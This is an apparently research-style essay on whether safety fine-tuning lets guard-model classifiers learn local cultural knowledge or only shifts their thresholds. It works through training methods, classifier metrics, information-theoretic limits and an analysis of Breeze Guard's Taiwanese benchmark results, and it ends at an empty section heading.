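# Can safety fine-tuning add socio-cultural knowledge a base model lacks, or does it only adjust decision boundaries?

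## How a safety classifier is made, and what it needs to know

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or safeguard, is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use one to filter users' messages (prompts) before they reach the chatbot, and often the chatbot's replies (responses) as well. Most recent safety classifiers are language models retrained to output these labels.

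Safety classifiers are trained mostly on English data, so they can miss a slur or a fraud that circulates in only one country. Developers can add labelled local examples, but whether that works depends on what the extra training changes inside the model. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, argue that it mostly shifts the boundary between harmful and harmless, and cannot easily supply knowledge of a society that the base model lacks. Judging that claim requires knowing how developers train and score these classifiers, and what counts as local knowledge.

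### The stages of training

The developer first pre-trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The model learns most of what it knows about words, people and institutions at this stage. The pre-trained model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the plain pre-trained Llama 2 produced only malformed output when prompted for a safety verdict.

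Some developers then add continued pre-training, which is more next-token prediction on another large body of text, such as one country's news and forums. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists budgets of roughly 100 billion to 500 billion tokens for Southeast Asian models. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes training a model of 8 billion parameters, a common size for a safety classifier, on 47.4 billion tokens of Thai text. The run took about 36 hours on 64 H100 processors, or about 2,300 processor-hours.

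Next, instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, which turns it from a text-continuer into an assistant. In the last stage, safety fine-tuning, the developer trains it on texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Inan and colleagues used 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for Llama Guard, which set the pattern for most later classifiers. They kept a quarter for testing and trained for 500 steps on one machine with eight processors. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger set of 1.19 million examples. Chu, Wang and Huang's *TWGuard* (2026) used 16,267 examples and a single older processor.

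The base model is the model that safety fine-tuning starts from, and developers use different kinds. Llama Guard 3 starts from a model with pre-training only, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, while Qwen3Guard starts from an instruction-tuned one. Chu and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3, which was already a safety classifier. Hsu and colleagues started from Breeze 2, a Llama 3 model with continued pre-training on Traditional Chinese text. So models described as "only fine-tuned" can have quite different amounts of prior learning.

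The stages also differ in how much each example can teach. In pre-training, the model learns to predict every token. Existing safety classifiers, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out, learn to predict a single verdict token, so label-only training never penalises the model for failing to predict an unfamiliar slang word in a prompt or the words around it. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. In the training set that Chu and colleagues used, where 7.18% of the prompts are harmful, all the verdicts together carry about 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. Rationale training, in which the model also learns to write out why a text is harmful, gives a richer signal, and a rationale can state a local fact directly. Hsu and colleagues trained on every example both ways.

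### Retraining all the weights, or a small added set

A developer can let safety fine-tuning change every weight in the network. The cheaper and now very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, which Chu and colleagues chose, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of that number.

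The evidence suggests that even so small an addition could store facts as well as shift a boundary. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It did worse when the added matrices covered only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and in some runs when each training step used a large batch of examples. It also fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices, as happens in pre-training. A few thousand labelled prompts are far below that limit, so if a LoRA-trained classifier fails to pick up a local fact, limited capacity is probably not the reason. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so equal accuracy on the training task does not guarantee that they generalise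 alike.

### From the first token to a harm score

At each step a language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token it could output next. A classifier of the Llama Guard type begins its output with either "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual way to turn the two logits, $z$, into a harm score for a text $x$:

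$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.73. The operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. The default is 0.5. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used this threshold for the classifiers it tested in Singapore and called it the intuitive choice for most practitioners. The threshold can also vary with the use. For the same Bangla classifier, *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.43 for research and 0.35 for uses where a missed harm is more serious.

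Chu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on 665 prompts from Taiwan, of which 133 were harmful. Their results correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 75 | 58 | 133 |
| Harmless prompts | 14 | 518 | 532 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 75 of 89, or 0.84. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 75 of 133, or 0.56. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake: 14 of 532, or 0.026. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, their harmonic mean:

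$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.68$$

F1 does not count the 518 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly passed, so it depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts in the test. With ten times as many harmless prompts and the same error rates, the same classifier would raise 140 false alarms instead of 14, and its F1 would drop to 0.43.

A classifier's F1 score also depends on its threshold. In an invented example, lowering the threshold catches 30 more harmful prompts but adds 30 false alarms. F1 rises from 0.68 to 0.74 and the false positive rate triples, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

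Two other measures avoid this by using every threshold at once. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under it, called ROC AUC or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful texts in the test, which is 0.20 in the table above. Both areas depend only on how the scores rank the texts, so moving the threshold picks a different point on the curve without changing the area.

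Qwen3Guard's published results show how much this matters. The model has a middle label, "controversial", which the user can count as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode, with the same weights. On Aegis, a test with a stricter definition of harm, strict mode does better, with 91.4% against 76.0% in loose mode.

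A classifier that ranks prompts poorly can also get a high F1. On the English benchmark AegisSafetyTest, Hsu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for their own classifier and 0.87 for IBM's Granite Guardian, but the AUCs are 0.70 and 0.92. The test contains 233 harmful prompts out of 359, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 0.79.

Thresholds can also be hard to adjust in practice. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, another widely used classifier, make most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Because most scores are near 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 may change very few verdicts, and the useful setting may be much closer to zero.

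### Local knowledge and local policy

Local knowledge is what members of a society know about its words, stereotypes, institutions and typical frauds. The simplest kind is knowing what words mean. Speakers of Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, commonly express frustration by talking about jumping onto the metro track. Chua and colleagues found that most of the classifiers they tested flagged this as serious self-harm. Classifiers that lack knowledge of local usage raise false alarms like this one and also miss harmful content.

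Stereotypes and implications are harder to look up, because a sentence can convey them with only harmless words. In Taiwan, calling someone "so Hakka" for haggling over a small sum is an insult only to listeners who know the stereotype that Hakka people are stingy, and a dictionary entry for "Hakka" would not help those who don't.

A safety classifier also needs knowledge of scripts, the usual sequences of events in familiar situations. In one Taiwanese fraud, a supposed shop employee reports a billing error and sends the customer to a cash machine to cancel the instalments. Each step sounds like ordinary customer service, so recognising the fraud requires knowing that cash machines cannot cancel instalments and that this story usually ends with the customer transferring money to the caller.

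Policy is a separate matter. It is the rule for deciding which content counts as harmful. Chu and colleagues give the example of prompts about same-sex marriage, which may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. The labels would differ because the two societies judge harm differently, not because people in either place lack a fact. A classifier that mislabels such prompts for one country may fully understand them but apply another country's rule.

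Developers can change a classifier's policy without retraining it, because the policy is short enough to fit in the prompt. Llama Guard takes its list of harm categories as part of the input. In training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and relabelled the example "safe", so that the model would learn to follow the written list. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which follows a different policy, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. A glossary of local slang could go into the prompt in the same way, but somebody would have to write it and keep it current, and implications and scripts are hard to write as entries.

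### What fine-tuning might change

The mathematics of the harm score separates the possible effects of fine-tuning. By the last layer, the network has turned a text $x$ into a long list of numbers, $h(x)$, its internal representation. The two logits are weighted sums of those numbers, so the harm score has the form

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{flag if } s(x) \ge \tau$$

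where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $w$ is a set of weights, $b$ is a constant (often zero) and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The least that fine-tuning can do is the equivalent of changing $\tau$: the classifier becomes stricter or more lenient across the board. The mix of training labels alone can have this effect. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of harmless examples made a model pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. (Their account of a later step has the direction reversed, so the sensitivity is a safer lesson than its sign.)

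Fine-tuning can also change the readout, $w$ and $b$, which converts the representation into a score. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes an almost pure example of this, in which a small separate network, 0.16% of the size of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to predict harm from that model's internal states. The small network only had to learn to extract information the larger model already contained, and it reached an F1 of 82.7% on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

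Changing the threshold or the readout changes the decision boundary, but neither can separate two texts that have the same representation. If $h(x)$ encodes that a sentence mentions Hakka people but doesn't encode the stereotype, a new readout can catch an insult only by flagging every mention of them, including those in recipes. Distinguishing the insult from a recipe requires changing $h$ itself, which is what adding local knowledge would mean.

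In practice, the three effects occur together. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both alter the layers that compute $h(x)$, so the representation changes in every run, and that change alone is weak evidence of new knowledge. Training may amplify a distinction that was already there, or teach the model only to label one particular string "unsafe". A model that has learned what a slur means should also recognise it in unfamiliar sentences and distinguish an attack from a quotation. A rise in AUC or AUPRC, the standard measures, shows that more than the threshold has changed, but either a better readout or new knowledge can cause it.

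How a team should spend its money when its classifier misses local scams depends on the cause. The team can fix a bad threshold in an afternoon with a few hundred labelled examples. Fixing a bad readout takes some thousands of local labels and perhaps one processor. If the base model lacks the knowledge and fine-tuning cannot supply it efficiently, more labelled examples protect only against the terms and scripts they contain, and fraudsters change their scripts. The team would then do better to switch to a base model with local pre-training or pay for continued pre-training itself.

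A base model with a regional name may still lack local knowledge. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore continued pre-training a 30-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, using 32 processors for 114 hours. The training data was weighted towards question answering, reasoning, code and translation over general web text, and had no dedicated Filipino component. The model also kept its original tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the tokenizer of an earlier SEA-LION model. A team that wants a classifier to recognise scams in Manila would have to test whether this base model contains that knowledge before switching to it.

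## The argument that detection depends on the base model

MediaTek Research, the research arm of a Taiwanese chip company, published the safety classifier Breeze Guard in March 2026. In the paper's abstract, Hsu and colleagues state their central hypothesis that detecting local harms requires the base model to already have cultural grounding. They write that safety fine-tuning alone is "insufficient to introduce new socio-linguistic knowledge from scratch". They make a milder claim in Section 5.1, where they explain their choice of base model. They write that fine-tuning mainly teaches decision boundaries and output format, and "cannot easily inject new socio-cultural knowledge absent from the base model".

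The word "easily" matters, because it changes what would count as a refutation. One classifier that learned an unfamiliar stereotype from its fine-tuning data would refute the claim that this is impossible. It would hardly touch the claim that it is difficult. So there are two claims here:

- The strong claim is that safety fine-tuning cannot add local knowledge that the base model lacks.
- The weak claim is that it can, but inefficiently, and with poor generalisation beyond the training examples.

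Based on their hypothesis, Hsu and colleagues also advise starting from a base model with local pre-training. This could be good advice even if the strong claim is false, since a local base model may need fewer labels. But even if the strong claim is true, switching to a local model would not help detect the stereotype about Hakka people if the global model had already learned it from Taiwanese forum posts.

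The direct evidence in section 5.1 is a pair of case studies. Before any safety training, Hsu and colleagues gave two insulting sentences to the instruction-tuned versions of Breeze 2 and IBM's Granite 3.3, both with 8 billion parameters. Breeze 2 recognised both insults. Granite interpreted "Hakka" in one sentence as a neutral ethnic noun, and interpreted the other, which mocked people with intellectual disabilities, as a personal complaint. Two prompts are very little evidence, but they suggest that the two models began with different knowledge. They don't show what Granite would have learned from the same fine-tuning.

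Breeze 2 is an awkward example for the strong claim. Much of its Taiwanese knowledge came from continued pre-training on news, forums, legal texts and public documents, so a model can evidently gain local knowledge after its original pre-training. The dispute is over whether fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples can also add such knowledge.

### The case with a frozen representation

The argument is at its strongest when the developer freezes the layers that compute the representation $h(x)$ and trains only the readout. Call the text $X$ and its correct label $Y$. The score then depends on the text only through $h(X)$, and the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, applies:

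$$I\big(Y;\, s(h(X))\big) \;\le\; I\big(Y;\, h(X)\big) \;\le\; I(Y;\, X)$$

Here the mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits of information that $B$ provides about $A$. A processing step can lose information about the label but cannot add any.

"Splitting a bill this small is so Hakka" is an insult, but "This soup is so Hakka" is not. If the two sentences are equally common and $h$ maps both to the same point, then $I(Y; h(X)) = 0$, every readout gives both the same score, and no threshold labels more than half of them correctly, even with more training labels.

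That premise almost never holds exactly in real models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, give different prompts different final representations with probability one. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same representation. So in principle $I(Y; h(X))$ equals $I(Y; X)$, and the inequality doesn't rule anything out.

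A weaker form of the argument still holds, because two representations can differ by too little to be useful. For a linear readout, the gap between the two sentences' logits is $w \cdot \big(h(x_1) - h(x_2)\big)$, which is at most the length of $w$ times the distance between the two points. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 require a logit gap of about 4.4. If the points are only 0.001 apart, $w$ must have a length of at least about 4,400. A readout that steep could also react to equally small differences caused by trivial changes, such as an extra comma, so it could fit the training sentences and fail on others.

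In practice, then, detection depends on how easily a readout can extract the distinction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this by counting the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver, when both have the representations but only the sender has the labels. The message is short if the representations already separate insults from innocent mentions, but approaches one bit per label if they don't and the labels are evenly split.

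### Why the proof does not reach ordinary fine-tuning

To train Breeze Guard, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model in Breeze 2, so the representation was not frozen. They did freeze the image-processing parts, but a text classifier never uses those. Training replaces $h$ with a new function $h'$, which depends on the fine-tuning examples as well as on the base model. The two Hakka sentences can therefore be almost identical under $h$ but far apart under $h'$. The inequality still holds for $h'$, but it no longer limits the classifier to distinctions that were accessible in the base model.

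Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much instruction tuning shifts a model's representations. In the open model OLMo2-32B, a standard index of similarity between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. On its own, this fits the view that fine-tuning mostly changes the layers near the output.

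Another of their experiments, however, suggests that the task needs more than a new decision boundary. They divided the 13-billion-parameter version into ten blocks of layers, trained one block at a time, and tested on ToxiGen, a set of subtle hate speech. Training a middle block gave 47.7% accuracy, and training the last block gave 38.2%. If the task needed only a new boundary, training the last block should have worked about as well. But all ten accuracies were below 50%, so this is weak evidence about classifiers that detect toxicity well.

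### How much a label can teach

Once the representation can change, the limit on new knowledge comes from the training data. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, define a suitable quantity, $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$, where $w$ here means all the trained weights. It is the information that the weights contain about the training labels $\mathbf{y}$, given the texts $\mathbf{x}$. It cannot exceed the information in the labels themselves, so for $n$ binary labels,

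$$I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) \;\le\; H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) \;\le\; n \text{ bits}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the labels. Hsu and colleagues generated about 12,000 prompts, so their harmful-or-harmless verdicts carry at most 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. Using each prompt twice, with and without a rationale, does not raise this limit, because repeating a label adds no information. Labels that name one of their six risk categories or "no risk" would carry up to 2.8 bits each, about 4.2 kilobytes in all. Both figures are small even for fine-tuning. Thinking Machines put the training data at this stage at a megabit to a gigabit.

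The true figure is lower still when the base model can already guess the answers. If it is right 90% of the time and is 90% confident in each answer, each label adds only 0.47 bits on average. The model learns most from labels on unfamiliar material.

Even so, 12,000 bits can store a useful list. Picking out 200 slurs from a vocabulary of 100,000 terms takes

$$\log_2 \binom{100{,}000}{200} \approx 2{,}100 \text{ bits}$$

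which is about a sixth of the budget. Label-only training could therefore teach a classifier to flag every slur on the list without exceeding the bound.

The label "unsafe" does not explain why an example is unsafe. It is the same whether a word mocks a disability or an ethnic group, or whether the word is harmless and the rest of the sentence contains a threat. The classifier has to infer the reason by comparing examples, or classify without it.

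The labels also contain no direct information about a held-out term, meaning a slur, stereotype or scam that is kept out of the fine-tuning data and used only for testing. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes labeled examples of three slurs for migrant workers, and a fourth is held out. If the base model was trained on similar forum posts containing all four, it probably represents them similarly, and a classifier that learns to flag three will tend to flag the fourth. If the fourth is unfamiliar to the base model, the classifier can detect it only from the surrounding words. Success on a held-out term may therefore reflect knowledge that was already in the base model.

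However, the bound covers only the information that the labels add once the texts are given, so it doesn't limit what the weights absorb from the texts themselves. For example, if twenty harmful prompts use an unknown word beside familiar expressions of contempt, they contain clues to the word's meaning, and those clues affect the weight updates. Label-only training rewards the model for using the clues only as far as they improve its verdicts, so the incentive to use them is weak but not zero.

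Rationales carry much more information than binary labels. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates, from the approximate sizes of GPT-4 and its training data, that a model has about 3 bits of capacity for each training token. At that rate, a 50-token rationale carries 150 bits, and 12,000 rationales carry 1.8 million bits (225 kilobytes), 150 times as much as the binary labels. The real figure is probably well below this because rationales for similar scams repeat one another.

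A rationale's content matters more than its length. For example, Hsu and colleagues' training set includes the cash-machine fraud, with a rationale stating that these machines cannot cancel instalments. For this kind of training, the strong claim holds only if the model cannot learn a fact stated in its training data, or cannot use that fact elsewhere.

A small bit count is also a poor guide to how much training can change behaviour. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model often receives a single pass-or-fail reward after writing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Critics infer that such training can only bring out abilities the base model already has. Yet reinforcement learning succeeds in practice, which the post calls puzzling. The label bound is a reason to expect label-only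 training to add little knowledge, but it doesn't show that the effect on a classifier will be small.

### The three works cited for the claim

Hsu and colleagues cite two works for the idea that a classifier's judgement comes from pre-training and a third for the idea that fine-tuning cannot easily add knowledge. None of the three studied cultural knowledge or safety classifiers.

The first paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), introduced GPT-3 and showed that a large pre-trained model can perform many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This supports the premise that pre-training gives a model a great deal of ability. It cannot establish a limit on what fine-tuning can do, because few-shot prompting involves no fine-tuning.

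Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, come closer. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the representations of 25 language models to detect properties such as a verb's tense or whether a subject is singular. They used the probes' accuracy to predict how well each model would do after fine-tuning on six English tasks, including detecting paraphrases and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Predictions from only three probe results had 40% to 80% less error than predictions from random features.

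So what a model represents before fine-tuning predicts how well it performs afterwards, as both claims require. But this is a correlation, and 20 of the 25 models were copies that Zhu and colleagues had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text. A damaged model may do worse on both measures even if fine-tuning did not depend on the probed property. Zhu and colleagues also did not try to teach a model something it lacked.

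The third work is the most relevant, and its results support both sides of the argument. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with training only the readout on a frozen representation. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images of the same kind as the training set (85.1% against 82.9%), but less accurate on images of a different kind, such as photographs after training on sketches (59.3% against 66.2%).

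Their explanation uses a simplified linear model $f(x) = v^\top B x$, in which $B$ computes the representation and $v$ is the readout. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,\big(XB^\top v - Y\big)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient leaves $Bu$ unchanged. Suppose each entry of a text classifier's input $x$ counts one word. A held-out slur never occurs in the training texts, so its column in $X$ is all zeros and fine-tuning leaves its pre-trained representation unchanged. But the readout has adapted to the changed representations of the trained words, so it may fit the slur's representation badly.

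This is a good argument for the weak claim, at least by analogy. Fine-tuning changes how a model handles inputs like those it trains on and generalises poorly to others. But real networks share weights across inputs, so the separation between the two groups is less clean. In one of the image experiments, representations moved by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training set and 0.0167 for the others, about 11% less.

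The same paper supports the claim that fine-tuning generalises poorly, but one of its results counts against the strong claim that fine-tuning only adjusts a boundary. Kumar and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the pre-trained representation is already good. When the representation has errors, they prove that, under mild conditions, full fine-tuning does better than training only a readout on new examples of the same kind, because it can repair the representation to fit the data. They found that full fine-tuning could also do better on different kinds of images when the pre-trained representation was worse. A base model that lacks local knowledge resembles these cases more than the one in the main theorem.

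### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general version of this idea in *LIMA*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. They inferred that a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

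Most of *LIMA*'s evaluation tested the style and general helpfulness of the answers, but a small safety test is more relevant here. With 13 safety-related examples in its training set, the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit, as it is in many local harms. *LIMA* did not test whether the failures came from missing knowledge or from too few examples.

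*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* took the hypothesis further and found that a base model could perform strongly as an assistant with well-chosen examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Later work tested skills that are easier to score objectively. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while accuracy on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with more data. A Llama 3 model trained on the *LIMA* examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time, so judging by style can make fine-tuning look more superficial than it is. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx also taught a model recent news events by fine-tuning,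 with some success, and they call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) is the closest test of the idea that only the boundary moves. It defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model gains when training changes only the final linear layer, which is nearly the readout-only case above. Changing that layer was enough to reproduce most of the gains in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not those in school mathematics or on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

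For ordinary harms this favours the boundary view, probably because pre-training already covers what an insult or a weapon is. The result for local harms could support either view. Recognising the Hakka insult is a safety task, but it also requires specific knowledge, and the final layer fell short on the knowledge-heavy tasks.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge need not be linearly encoded to be present. They replace the question of which layers change with one about size. For a task $T$, a target performance $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

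$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or new weights, so its length puts all these ways of adapting a model on one scale. The hypothesis is then that a pre-trained model makes this length very small for many hard tasks.

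The programs were often tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on the same kind of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Reaching peak performance could take a far longer program, about 6.2 gigabytes for one smaller model. After instruction tuning and other post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although the post-training data had included the benchmarks' own training sets. For safety classifiers, this suggests that an instruction-tuned base model may need much less fine-tuning than a purely pre-trained one, even when both contain the same local knowledge.

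The definition also helps make the two claims more precise. Let $T$ be detecting Taiwanese scams at an F1 of 0.8. The weak claim is that $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is much larger for a global base model than for a local one. The strong claim can't be stated exactly in these terms, because a long enough program can contain the missing knowledge. It can only be true of fine-tuning data of a stated size and kind, such as 12,000 binary labels. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test a task that depends on local knowledge, and their figures are only upper bounds because nobody can compute the shortest program.

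### What each version predicts

The strong and weak claims have a rival, which is that safety fine-tuning adds local knowledge readily. The three lead to different expectations when a base model lacks the relevant knowledge:

| Test | Strong claim | Weak claim | Fine-tuning adds knowledge readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained slurs in unfamiliar sentences | Flags attacks and quotations alike | Separates them mainly in sentences like the training examples | Separates them reliably |
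| Same fine-tuning on a local and a global base model | Gap persists however many examples are added | Gap narrows slowly, mostly on trained terms | Gap closes within a few thousand examples |
| Full fine-tuning compared with readout only | Full fine-tuning only memorises more strings | Full fine-tuning wins on trained terms | Full fine-tuning also wins on related harms |
| Rationales that state a local fact | No better than labels alone | Help with similar prompts | Help wherever the fact applies |
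| Questions put to the base model beforehand | Wrong answers predict which harms the classifier misses | Wrong answers predict misses outside the training set | Wrong answers predict little |

A held-out item can help distinguish the three views if the training data teaches a fact that bears on the item without mentioning it. For example, a rationale might explain that cash machines cannot cancel a payment, and the test might use a different story, such as a fake tax refund, that also ends at a cash machine. The three views predict the same result for a term the base model already knows, which is that the classifier can learn to flag it. They also all predict failure if neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data contains any information about the term, unless the rest of the sentence makes the answer clear.

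The advice to start from a local base model is harder to use as a test between the three views. Under both the strong and weak claims, a local base model should do better with the same labels, and under the rival view it could do so when labels are scarce. Breeze Guard scores higher than Granite Guardian on Taiwanese prompts, but this result fits all three views because the classifiers differ in both their fine-tuning data and their base models.

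## What comparisons of finished local classifiers show

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned a Taiwanese base model, and the resulting classifier outperformed a leading global one on Taiwanese prompts. A month later, in April 2026, Chu and colleagues also reported a high score on Taiwanese prompts, but they had started from a global model with no continued pre-training on Taiwanese data. Neither team trained a local and a global base model on the same examples, so the scores alone cannot show where a classifier's knowledge came from. The training data, test prompts and pattern of errors are more informative.

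### Breeze Guard's training data

Breeze Guard starts from the instruction-tuned version of Breeze 2 with 8 billion parameters. Experts wrote example prompts for the training set in six categories: scams, illegal financial advice, medical misinformation, gender discrimination, hatred of ethnic and social groups, and political manipulation. Hsu and colleagues expanded these into more than 12,000 prompts with Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, which they chose because it would write harmful text for safety research when several other models refused. They varied the names, amounts of money, messaging apps and tone, and added harmless lookalikes such as genuine bank notices. A teacher model proposed labels, and annotators reviewed a large part of the set.

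According to MediaTek Research's *Breeze Guard 26*, the released model's documentation, half of the prompts were harmful and training made three passes over the data. Each prompt appeared both with and without a written reason, which gave about 24,000 training records. The finished classifier can also work with or without one.

This training set contains a lot of local knowledge. The category definitions used to create it include fake delivery alerts from the shopping site Shopee, "investment teachers" who recruit victims in chat groups, the rumour that shrimp and lemon juice are a dangerous combination, and the political insult "Green Taliban". All four also appear in the test set, TS-Bench, because Hsu and colleagues based both sets on the same definitions. They kept templates and topics from overlapping between the splits of their training data, but they don't describe checking for overlap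 between the training data and TS-Bench. A high TS-Bench score could therefore come from what Breeze 2 learned in pre-training or from fine-tuning prompts on the same subjects.

Gemini, a global model, wrote most of the data that taught Breeze Guard about Taiwanese harms, which is also some evidence against the idea that global models lack Taiwanese knowledge. But we can infer little from this about a small model like Granite, because Gemini had human examples and detailed instructions and is presumably much larger than 8 billion parameters.

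### The TS-Bench results

TS-Bench has 400 prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful prompts divide evenly among the six categories, about 33 in each. The harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording. For example, TS-Bench pairs a fake Shopee alert about a failed payment with a real order confirmation, and a message spreading the shrimp rumour with one debunking it.

Hsu and colleagues compared Breeze Guard with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which also has 8 billion parameters. These are the F1 scores:

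| | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Breeze Guard, with reasoning | Breeze Guard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Illegal financial advice | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Group hatred | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

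Nearly all of the difference between Breeze Guard and Granite comes from scams and financial advice, although Hsu and colleagues conclude that global safety models lack the cultural background needed to detect local harms. Across the other four categories, Granite averages 0.888 and Breeze Guard averages 0.925 when it gives only verdicts.

Granite, an international safety model, got a perfect score on the political category, although they had predicted that such models would be unlikely to recognise its local insults, such as "Green Taliban" and "Blue-White Pigs", which depend on the colours of Taiwan's parties. Granite may have more knowledge of Taiwanese politics than they assumed, or the category may not require it, since calling people Taliban or pigs is hostile whichever party they support.

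The evaluation plan includes AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, but the published TS-Bench results include only F1. Some of the gap could therefore come from Granite's threshold being too strict for these prompts. Hsu and colleagues also report no TS-Bench score for Breeze 2 before safety fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these results how much the fine-tuning added.

### How much could be chance

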